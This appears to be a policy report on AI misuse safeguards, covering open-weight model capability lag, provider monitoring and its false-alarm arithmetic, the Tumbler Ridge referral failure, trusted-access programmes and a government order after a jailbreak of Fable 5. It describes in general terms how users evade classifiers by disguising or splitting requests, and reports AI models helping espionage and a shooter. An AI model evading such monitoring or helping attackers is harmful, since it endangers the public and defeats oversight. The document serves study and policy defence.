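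Other evidence is less clear about whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, rate the best open-weight model in late October as equal to the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview appeared at about that time, in late March or April. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, but by then those were well ahead of Mythos Preview.

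Since the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November, anyone has been able to download a model that performs about as well as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The delay therefore seems to have lasted between just under five months and about seven. The range AISI gave in July proved accurate, although AISI had warned that it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that closed models had made in the spring.

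Not everyone can run the largest models, because they need expensive machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Clark's *Import AI 465*, far too many for a home computer. But in 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a home computer could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

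By Anthropic's count, defenders in Project Glasswing used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure does not measure how many dangerous flaws remained, or how many organisations had installed the fixes by the time GLM-5.3 came out. The restriction also kept defenders outside the programme from using the model, which was Z.ai's complaint about closed models. Admitting more defenders protects more systems but makes a leak or misuse more likely.

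In October, disclosures of critical flaws came so fast that some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who had previously written about the benefits of open models, described the month as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But Lambert took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to fix the flaws.

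A new delay has already begun. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. If the lag of four to seven months holds from that date, an open-weight model will match the two Astra models between April and July 2027.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a danger they had found in models nobody outside could yet use. Each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first and were withholding their methods, and they did not name the affected algorithms. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and said the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers, were unaffected.

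Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency, too, saw no immediate threat. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the post-quantum standards.

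An attacker who wants Mythos Preview's hacking skill needs the model, but a mathematical method can spread in a short document, and once it has spread, no safeguard on a model can contain it. Other researchers may also find the method independently, as two companies already have. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

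Both companies also brought their own switch to the post-quantum standards forward to the first half of 2027. If open-weight models took four to seven months to make the same discovery, they would make it between April and July, so even the two companies that knew first might finish only just in time. The interval could be longer, because the models that made the discovery first were unreleased and AISI measured its lag on hacking rather than mathematics. It could be shorter if someone leaks the method.

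According to Digg, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

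## What AI providers can detect on their own services

As long as only closed models have a dangerous capability, anyone who wants to misuse it has to use a service that the provider can monitor. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* surveys monitoring alongside four other safeguards: filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, controlling access and testing before release. Monitoring can still work when the other four have failed to stop an attacker, and it can help the provider identify that person. How much harm it prevents depends on how many attackers the provider detects among its customers and how it responds.

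### From sign-up to police referral

Monitoring begins when a customer signs up. The customer typically gives an email address, often a phone number or payment card, and connects from a particular device and internet address. Software can compare these details with those of banned accounts to find groups of accounts that share a card and banned users who return without carefully hiding who they are. The provider can learn little from these details about what the customer intends. It is also misled by them when an attacker uses somebody else's account, as the extortionists with the stolen access key did. Identity checks, which some companies require for restricted capabilities, reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

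Providers can check users' requests with classifiers, which are programs, sometimes themselves language models, that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. Clifford explains in *Preventing AI Misuse* that developers can train classifiers on labelled examples and apply them to both the user's request and the model's answer. Checking the answer helps because an innocent-looking question can draw a dangerous reply. Classifiers can block an answer before anyone reads it, but if each check covers only one exchange, a user may get past them by disguising a request or splitting it across several exchanges. Clifford notes that users got around GPT-4's safeguards within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on them. Filters have changed a lot since then, but the American investigators who asked four leading chatbots for terrorist plans in 2026 still got them.

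By analyzing many conversations together, providers can detect misuse that a single check misses. If a user repeatedly sets off the filter, the provider can mark the account as high-risk. Software can also look for a series of harmless requests that together amount to a plan. These methods require records of past conversations, which is why providers and business customers argue over how long to keep them. The methods fail if an attacker spreads the work over several providers, because each provider then has only part of the plan.

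A human reviewer can read a flagged conversation in context and recognise, for example, that a user asking about poisons is writing a detective novel. But reviewers are slow, and they know only what the user told the chatbot. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). No one had both this police history and the attacker's violent conversations, which OpenAI held.

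If the reviewer confirms a violation, the provider can restrict or ban the account immediately, without anyone's permission. This stops the model from helping, but the user may still pursue the plan. The provider can also warn other AI companies, though a warning only helps if they can recognise the same person under a new name. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, the legal researcher de Mello Barreto (2025) argues for a central reporting system because a banned user can otherwise move to another model whose developer doesn't know about the ban.

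Finally, the provider can call the police, who can question a suspect, search a house and make an arrest. American law lets a provider hand over conversations if it reasonably believes that someone faces immediate danger of death or serious injury. As de Mello Barreto points out, the law does not clearly require this.

### 119 true alarms and 1.2 million false ones

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one in ten million of them were planning a serious attack, that would be 120 people. A classifier that flagged 99% of these people and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 119 attackers and 1.2 million innocent users.

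The chance that a flagged user is an attacker follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(attacker | flagged) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of users who are attackers, s is the share of attackers the classifier flags, and f is the share of innocent users it flags. With these numbers, the answer is about one in 10,000. Raising s would hardly help, since it is already close to 1. False alarms outnumber correct flags because attackers are so rare.

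Providers therefore use the classifier to decide which accounts to examine more closely. In the table, software next examines the whole history of each flagged account, and then people review the accounts that remain. Each of these two stages keeps 90% of the attackers and 1% of the innocent users who reach it. Both percentages are illustrative.

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent users remaining | Attackers as a share of those remaining |
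|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| First classifier | 119 | 1.2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Software review of account history | 107 | 12,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Human review | 96 | 120 | 4 in 9 |

Software review makes human review practical by reducing the number of accounts people must read. If each account takes half an hour, reading 1.2 million accounts a week would require 15,000 full-time reviewers, while reading 12,107 would require about 150. At the end of this process, a referral to the police would be nearly as likely to be right as wrong.

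But the three stages together miss 24 of the 120 attackers, or one in five. Every stage that removes false alarms also removes some true ones, so a provider can't reach a required rate of 99% by adding more filters. It could catch more attackers by relaxing the later stages, but it would then have to hire more reviewers and investigate more innocent people.

The calculation is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that the software review clears innocent users flagged by the classifier as easily as it would clear other innocent users, but the crime writer who confused the classifier may confuse the software review too. If the review cleared only 90% of innocent users instead of 99%, the provider would need about 1,500 reviewers. The calculation also assumes a false alarm rate of 0.1% per user. Because every message could trigger a false alarm, achieving that rate for users who send 100 messages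 a week would require the classifier to wrongly flag only about one message in 100,000.

Misuse is easier to detect when it involves a subject people rarely discuss. Few people ask detailed questions about making a virus more infectious, so a classifier limited to that subject only has to screen a much smaller group, and attackers make up a larger share of it. People planning violence are harder to identify because violent talk is far more common and most people who engage in it never hurt anyone.

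### Two disclosures of state-backed misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a spying campaign. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. In the ten days after detecting the activity, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

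The attackers had posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences, and had given Claude small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. The pattern across many requests revealed the attack, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic then built better classifiers for this kind of attack.

OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know who they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented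 seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI's investigators must have looked well beyond the chat logs, because its account also covers the front organisation and the published articles.

All three operations were large and lasted for some time, so investigators had many chances to find them. A lone attacker who needs help with two or three difficult steps leaves much less to find.

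A company can only report the misuse it detects, so published cases don't show how much it missed. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* says the most encouraging part of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is that the company had detected and disrupted the misuse it described. But the report would read the same whether Anthropic had caught nearly every attempt or one in a hundred.

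Outsiders could also estimate the detection rate by sending undercover testers and counting how many the provider flags. Or they could start with offenders whom the police found independently and check how many the provider had already flagged. If it had flagged 5 out of 20, that would suggest a rate of about 25%, although offenders caught by the police may also be easier for a provider to spot. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers have begun to use tests of safeguards to estimate the remaining risk.

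### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI banned the attacker's account without telling the police. About two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI has said that it tries not to over-enforce its rules, partly because a police visit to a user's home can be distressing.

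A test of imminence works poorly for the most serious misuses. Someone preparing a biological attack might need a model's help months before releasing a virus, so the conversations could be long over by the time the attack was imminent.

OpenAI also missed the attacker's return. It had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but she opened her second account on the same device, according to court documents described by NPR. Lawyers for people who were at the shooting allege in a lawsuit that she sent ChatGPT over 100 questions on explosives and on altering her weapons between June 2025 and February 2026, and that it treated them as routine. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports another allegation from the lawsuit, that she had played out the attack in dozens of exchanges with the chatbot. OpenAI has asked the court to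 dismiss the case. If the allegations are accurate, the company failed to act on the first warning signs and then failed to notice months of further ones.

The company was also slow to reach the right people after the shooting. British Columbia's government says that OpenAI had a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the next day and did not mention the account. OpenAI asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, a day after that meeting.

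O'Leary's letter says that specialists in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers a case. She wrote that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds at which its software raises an alarm.

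According to the letter, some of the work on the criteria took place "several months" earlier. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have reviewed its old bans under the new criteria and might have found the shooter's. Any company that lowers its threshold could review its old bans in the same way, because the people it banned under the old rule may still be dangerous.

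Outsiders still know little about OpenAI's handling of the case beyond what the company and the plaintiffs have chosen to make public. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and the attacker's interactions with its products, and in September ordered the company to produce them. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

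The province is also suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police, as its attorney general announced in the Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). She has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The premier wants a national threshold for when AI companies must contact the police.

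The federal government's own proposal, Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, does not go that far. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available. Operators would not have to tell the police, but McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, says they would have to publish any procedures for alerting the police and how often they alert them.

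A crisis worker might help someone who is desperate and undecided, but a determined attacker can close the window and now knows they have been detected. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) also seems to exclude private use, such as running a model offline on a laptop, because it defines a chatbot service as one that communicates over the internet and reaches the public through a website or application. DLA Piper expects the rules to take several years to come into force if Parliament passes them.

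### Reporting duties modelled on existing laws

Two American laws make private companies report suspected crimes by their customers, and de Mello Barreto considers both as models for AI. Under one, an online service that finds images of child sexual abuse must report them to a national clearing house, but it has no duty to look for them. Appeal courts have upheld this arrangement because the constitution's ban on unreasonable searches binds the government, not a company that chooses to search its own service.

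An equivalent law for AI would require a provider to report any suspected preparations for a catastrophic attack that it found. The clearing house could then warn other providers, which banning a user from one service does not do. But a company could avoid the duty by not looking for such preparations. It could also make looking impossible by moving models onto users' devices or by using encryption that lets its servers process requests without decrypting them. De Mello Barreto compares this with Meta, which reports abuse images it finds on public Facebook pages but cannot detect them in encrypted WhatsApp messages.

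The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain thresholds. An AI provider under a similar law could not avoid its duty by keeping no records. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records and because the rules covered specific kinds of transaction.

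Conversations fit this model less well than payments. A bank can report every cash deposit over a fixed sum, but no similar threshold identifies suspicious questions about viruses. If a provider can be fined for failing to report but never for reporting needlessly, it will send the police everything that its software flags. In the example above, skipping human review would produce 12,000 reports a week, of which 107 would concern attackers. The police would have to sort the reports themselves, probably with fewer people who understand the technology.

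A workable duty to report would therefore cover only a short list of catastrophic acts, require human review before a report, and replace "imminent" with a test that also covers acts that take a long time to prepare. It would not have required a report in the Tumbler Ridge case, because a shooting is not a catastrophe on that scale. A lower threshold for ordinary violence might save more lives in the short term, but it would send far more conversations to the police.

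### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting their children may ask a chatbot whether other parents have them too. A woman with a violent husband may ask how quickly a certain drug acts because she fears he is poisoning her. If users believe that a stranger may read these questions and call the police, some will not ask them, and those who most need help have the strongest reason not to. This harm would not appear in a company's statistics because unasked questions leave no record.

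The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, objects that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He distinguishes between regulating a chatbot's output and making a company monitor what users write to it. He also doubts that the duty could be limited to AI, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and stored documents, and the same argument for reporting would apply to all of it.

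False accusations would be common even with careful review. In the example, 120 innocent people remain on the final list each week. If they were different people every week, the police would investigate more than 6,000 innocent people a year because of one company's reports. A police visit may end with an apology, but it can also lead to a lost job or, if armed officers expect a killer, a death. Some groups would suffer more than others, because a classifier trained mostly on one language or culture will misclassify jokes and prayers from another.

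The most serious part of the objection is that once a company keeps a searchable record of what people have asked, a government can demand it for purposes far from terrorism, such as finding protesters or women who have had abortions. The government may not need a new law to get it. De Mello Barreto notes that companies may give in to informal pressure when the legal limits are unclear, and cites Mark Zuckerberg's regret at removing content at officials' request during the pandemic. A provider with users in a hundred countries would also face demands from governments that treat criticism of the ruler as extremism.

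The law gives some weight to these concerns. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in Carpenter v. United States that people can keep a right to privacy in phone location records even though a company holds them. De Mello Barreto thinks that blanket monitoring might be unconstitutional, and that conversations with AI could deserve more protection than bank records because they reveal intimate thoughts directly. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a Canadian law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. OpenAI itself cited users' "right to receive information and ideas" in its request to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

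Geist would make companies publish their standards for contacting the police and how often they do it. If the standards proved too strict, the government could set uniform ones. Publishing the standards would let the public judge them before a disaster, though it would not by itself have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025.

The objection is very strong against a general duty to read conversations for signs of crime. It is weaker against automatic checks for a few acts that could kill thousands of people, because such checks affect far fewer users and might prevent far greater harm. It still applies to these checks, since the same software could later be used to look for something else.

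### Monitoring that exposes fewer conversations

Providers can reduce how much user data their staff see. Clifford points out that software can report general patterns of misuse without anyone examining individual users' data. For example, a report might show that many accounts had started asking about the same industrial controller, and the provider could then improve its filters. The report would not identify the person planning an attack, so it cannot replace closer monitoring of the most serious risks.

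De Mello Barreto describes stronger limits for a system that does identify people. Software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The provider could pass on only the conversations that the software had flagged, and would delete its data after a fixed period unless a court ordered otherwise. The police could not use what they received to pursue lesser crimes. An independent board would check that the list of signs did not grow, and users could sue over improper access.

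The order of the steps also affects privacy. In the example, a provider that sent every first alarm to human reviewers would expose 1.2 million innocent people's conversations each week. If software reviewed the account histories first, that number would fall to about 12,000. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing has a similar aim for business customers.

These designs protect users well against a curious employee and fairly well against a thief, but less well against a government that can order the company to change the list of signs, particularly if the order is secret. They also don't improve accuracy. A reviewer who sees only the flagged passage may find it harder to recognise the detective novel, so protecting most users' privacy can lead to more false accusations against a few.

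### Where banned users go

A banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or go to a competitor. Suppose each provider would catch a certain attacker 80% of the time, independently of the others. With one provider, the attacker has a 20% chance of going unnoticed. If the attacker can start again elsewhere after each ban, the chance of going unnoticed at least once rises to 49% with three providers (1 − 0.8³) and 67% with five. The weakest provider matters most, because if one of the five catches nobody, an attacker who tries them all will get through.

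Shared warnings can reduce these chances, because a provider that knows about earlier bans can watch a new customer more closely. But if one company bans an innocent person by mistake, that person could lose access to every major service without knowing why or whom to ask for a correction. Any shared list would therefore need a way to appeal.

Warnings about a user have no effect on a model the user runs on their own machine. While open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a ban still hinders an attacker by leaving them with a weaker model. Once an open-weight model is good enough for the attack, a ban hinders them hardly at all. It mainly moves the attacker to a model nobody can monitor, and the provider loses its chance to see the plan.

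An attacker also learns from a ban that the provider has noticed something. According to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuit, ChatGPT told the attacker that if nobody had contacted her, her ban was almost certainly not a matter for the police. For the most dangerous users, a provider may therefore do better to contact the police before it closes the account, and to block dangerous answers in the meantime. The provider could then follow the user's plans for a few more days. But it would also be knowingly serving a possible killer, which few companies would want to explain if the police acted too late.

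## Restricting who can obtain a capable model

A provider can ban a user only after noticing something suspicious. A company can also decide in advance who gets a dangerous capability, and a government can try to decide for it. Restricting access in advance can stop attackers nobody has identified, but it also shuts out many people who would have done no harm.

### The trade-off between use and misuse

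Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. A restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, which is why they want high potential harm, insufficient alternatives and a targeted way to intervene before anyone imposes one. The comparison behind these conditions is simple. A restriction is worthwhile if:

share of misuse stopped × harm from misuse > share of legitimate use lost × value of legitimate use

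Suppose that each year a capability is worth $10 billion to honest users and its misuse would cause an expected $2 billion of harm. Withdrawing it from everyone would cost far more than it saved. If checks on users stopped 80% of the misuse and drove away 5% of the honest users, they would prevent $1.6 billion of harm at a cost of $0.5 billion. But if the expected harm were $100 billion, even a complete ban would be worthwhile. These figures are invented, and for real capabilities nobody knows the benefit or the expected harm well.

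An AI virology assistant that could coach someone through making a dangerous virus meets the conditions fairly clearly. Such a virus could kill millions of people, and vaccines would arrive too late for the first victims. The restriction can also be narrow, because few people need this kind of help and most of them work for a university or company that can vouch for them. A medical student could still ask how vaccines work. The restriction would mainly hurt capable researchers at institutions unknown to the provider, many of them in poorer countries.

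An AI model that finds software vulnerabilities is a harder case. It might help someone attack a hundred hospitals, but most cyberattacks do less damage and victims can often recover. Other measures, such as installing fixes and keeping backups, work well for some organisations and badly for others. The greatest difficulty is targeting the restriction, because defenders and attackers can give the model the same program and ask for its flaws, and almost any programmer might have a good reason to ask. Refusing everyone would leave flaws in place for attackers to find by other means.

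Anderljung and Hazell distinguish restrictions on uses, such as a filter that blocks certain requests from everyone, from restrictions on users, such as checking customers against a list of known scammers. A filter alone can't separate defenders from attackers when their requests are identical, so a provider that wants to serve defenders has to find out who is asking.

### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a provider gives a restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The restricted product can use the same model as the public one. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards. When Fable's classifiers block a request, the service sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Vetted customers who use Mythos mainly gain freedom from those blocks.

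OpenAI began its programme in February 2026, when it released a strong programming model (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In May it added a specialised model in a limited preview (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Many defenders still found that leading models refused too much of their work, and in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

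Anthropic first offered Mythos by invitation. By June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access through Project Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that qualifying users get advanced capabilities with fewer blocks, and that the original Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. Biologists can apply through a separate programme for advanced capabilities in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

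A check has to establish who the applicant is and whether the stated purpose is real. A hospital's security team can easily provide evidence of both by showing who employs it and which computers it protects. A freelance researcher who looks for security flaws in the evenings has less evidence to offer, although such researchers find many serious flaws. The check also covers only the applicant's circumstances on the day of the application, which may later change.

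A thief can bypass vetting by stealing an approved account. The extortionists who used another company's access key for three weeks had an ordinary account. A key to a trusted account would have given them the model without most of its blocks. Trusted accounts are therefore more valuable to steal, and a provider has good reason to require stronger logins for them and to limit which networks they can connect from.

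Insiders are harder to stop because they pass the checks legitimately. If 200 organisations each gave 50 employees access, and one employee in 20,000 were willing to abuse it, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one abuser among the 10,000 users. Among a million users, there would probably be around 50. The provider can still monitor these users, but abuse is harder than usual for its software to detect, because people whose job is to test defences routinely send requests that look like attacks.

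Keeping the programme small reduces these risks but leaves more defenders without help. The volunteers who maintain free software may have no employer to vouch for them, even though banks and hospitals depend on their code. Anthropic has tried to reach some of them with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Foreign organisations face a further obstacle when the American government has a say in who counts as trusted, as it did in June.

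### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Shortly before Fable's launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level hacking skill. Its solution was to block most of that skill in the public version of the model, Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

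Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received an order on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

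Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic obeyed but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter had given no details of the government's concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. As far as Anthropic could tell, the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic argued that no company could rule out narrower jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially halt all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent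 process set out in law.

The government relented in stages. In a letter dated 26 June and reported the next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Wingrove and Metz noted that the letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were known. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, as Sobhan (2026) also reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

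On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary programming work more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An attacker could keep retrying the technique, and if one attempt in a hundred got through, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But the provider would probably see dozens of blocked requests from the same account first, and Anthropic maintains that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

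By then Anthropic had repeated Amazon's demonstration on other models, and all of them could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Government researchers at CAISI had also tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. If so, the shutdown probably prevented few attacks, because anyone who wanted that help could get it elsewhere.

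Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had filed for a stock market listing weeks earlier and had much to lose. The government has not published its own analysis. Officials also had to decide before most of these comparisons existed, and if the technique had turned out to be a universal jailbreak, an 18-day interruption would have seemed well worth it.

Part of the trouble was that the company and the government had no common way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for companies and governments to share, and invited criticism of it. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability, if Anthropic's tests are right.

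The case shows that a government can cut off the whole world's access to a closed model in about a day, even when the company disagrees. But this power is crude, and officials who wanted to exclude foreigners also cut off American hospitals and security teams.

The order worked because every request to Fable passed through computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. No one has that control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A government could slow new downloads by ordering an American developer to stop offering the file and a website to take it down, but existing copies would still work, and their owners could share them. Even if Z.ai had been an American company willing to comply, it could not have restricted access to GLM-5.3 in September the way Anthropic restricted access to Fable in June.

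### Review before release

Ten days before it acted against Anthropic, the administration set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. President Trump created it on 2 June by signing an executive order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking skill. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the two then choose those partners together. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, which could make trusted access less limited to large firms.

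The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the use of export controls against Fable gave companies reason to fear the consequences of not cooperating, and *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the review "voluntary in name only".

Officials presented the detailed framework to industry on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it exempts open models and covers closed ones only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of which it defines clearly. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House was still keeping the framework secret in September.

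There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a published test of hacking skill would help developers train for it. Hiding which companies count as trusted partners is much harder to justify. One source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of firms attended the briefing, and smaller laboratories worry that such rules will entrench the large companies that sell closed models.

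The exemption also gives a developer that wants to avoid the review a reason to publish its model's weights, which is the only form of release that nobody can undo.

### Safety work before the weights are published

Users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its refusals at release give little assurance that modified versions will also refuse. The developer has to take effective precautions before releasing the weights.

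Developers can start by removing dangerous texts from the training data. The model may then have little dangerous knowledge to reveal, whereas training it to refuse requests leaves that knowledge in place. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2, as Anderljung and Hazell describe. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered material on dangerous biology. The filtering withstood attempts to teach the models the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and it did not appear to reduce unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents would get round the filter.

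Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than skills. A model can be useful without having been trained on papers about a particular virus, but hacking relies on the same understanding of software that makes a model useful to programmers. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggests this.

A developer can also test the most dangerous version of its model that an attacker might make. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes how the company trained modified versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Those versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase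 what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

This was a better test than counting refusals because it assumed that an attacker would remove them. But it could cover only the methods OpenAI knew in 2025, and the weights will still be available when people invent better ones. Comparing each release with existing open-weight models also misses the cumulative risk. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by only 5% over the previous one, each developer can correctly call its own contribution small, but together they raise it by 63%. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks has the same problem, because the spread of weaker tools lowers the score of the next jailbreak. A fixed limit on what any published model may enable would avoid this problem.

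Outside experts can also examine a model before its developer releases the weights. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, though they had no power to delay the release.

Developers can choose to provide that delay through staged release. A developer first offers the model through its own service, perhaps only to selected partners, and publishes the weights later. During the first stage, the developer can still fix a problem or withdraw the model, and defenders can look for the flaws that attackers will soon be able to find. Z.ai allowed two weeks between the stages for GLM-5.3, which is enough time to run many tests but too little for most hospitals to change anything.

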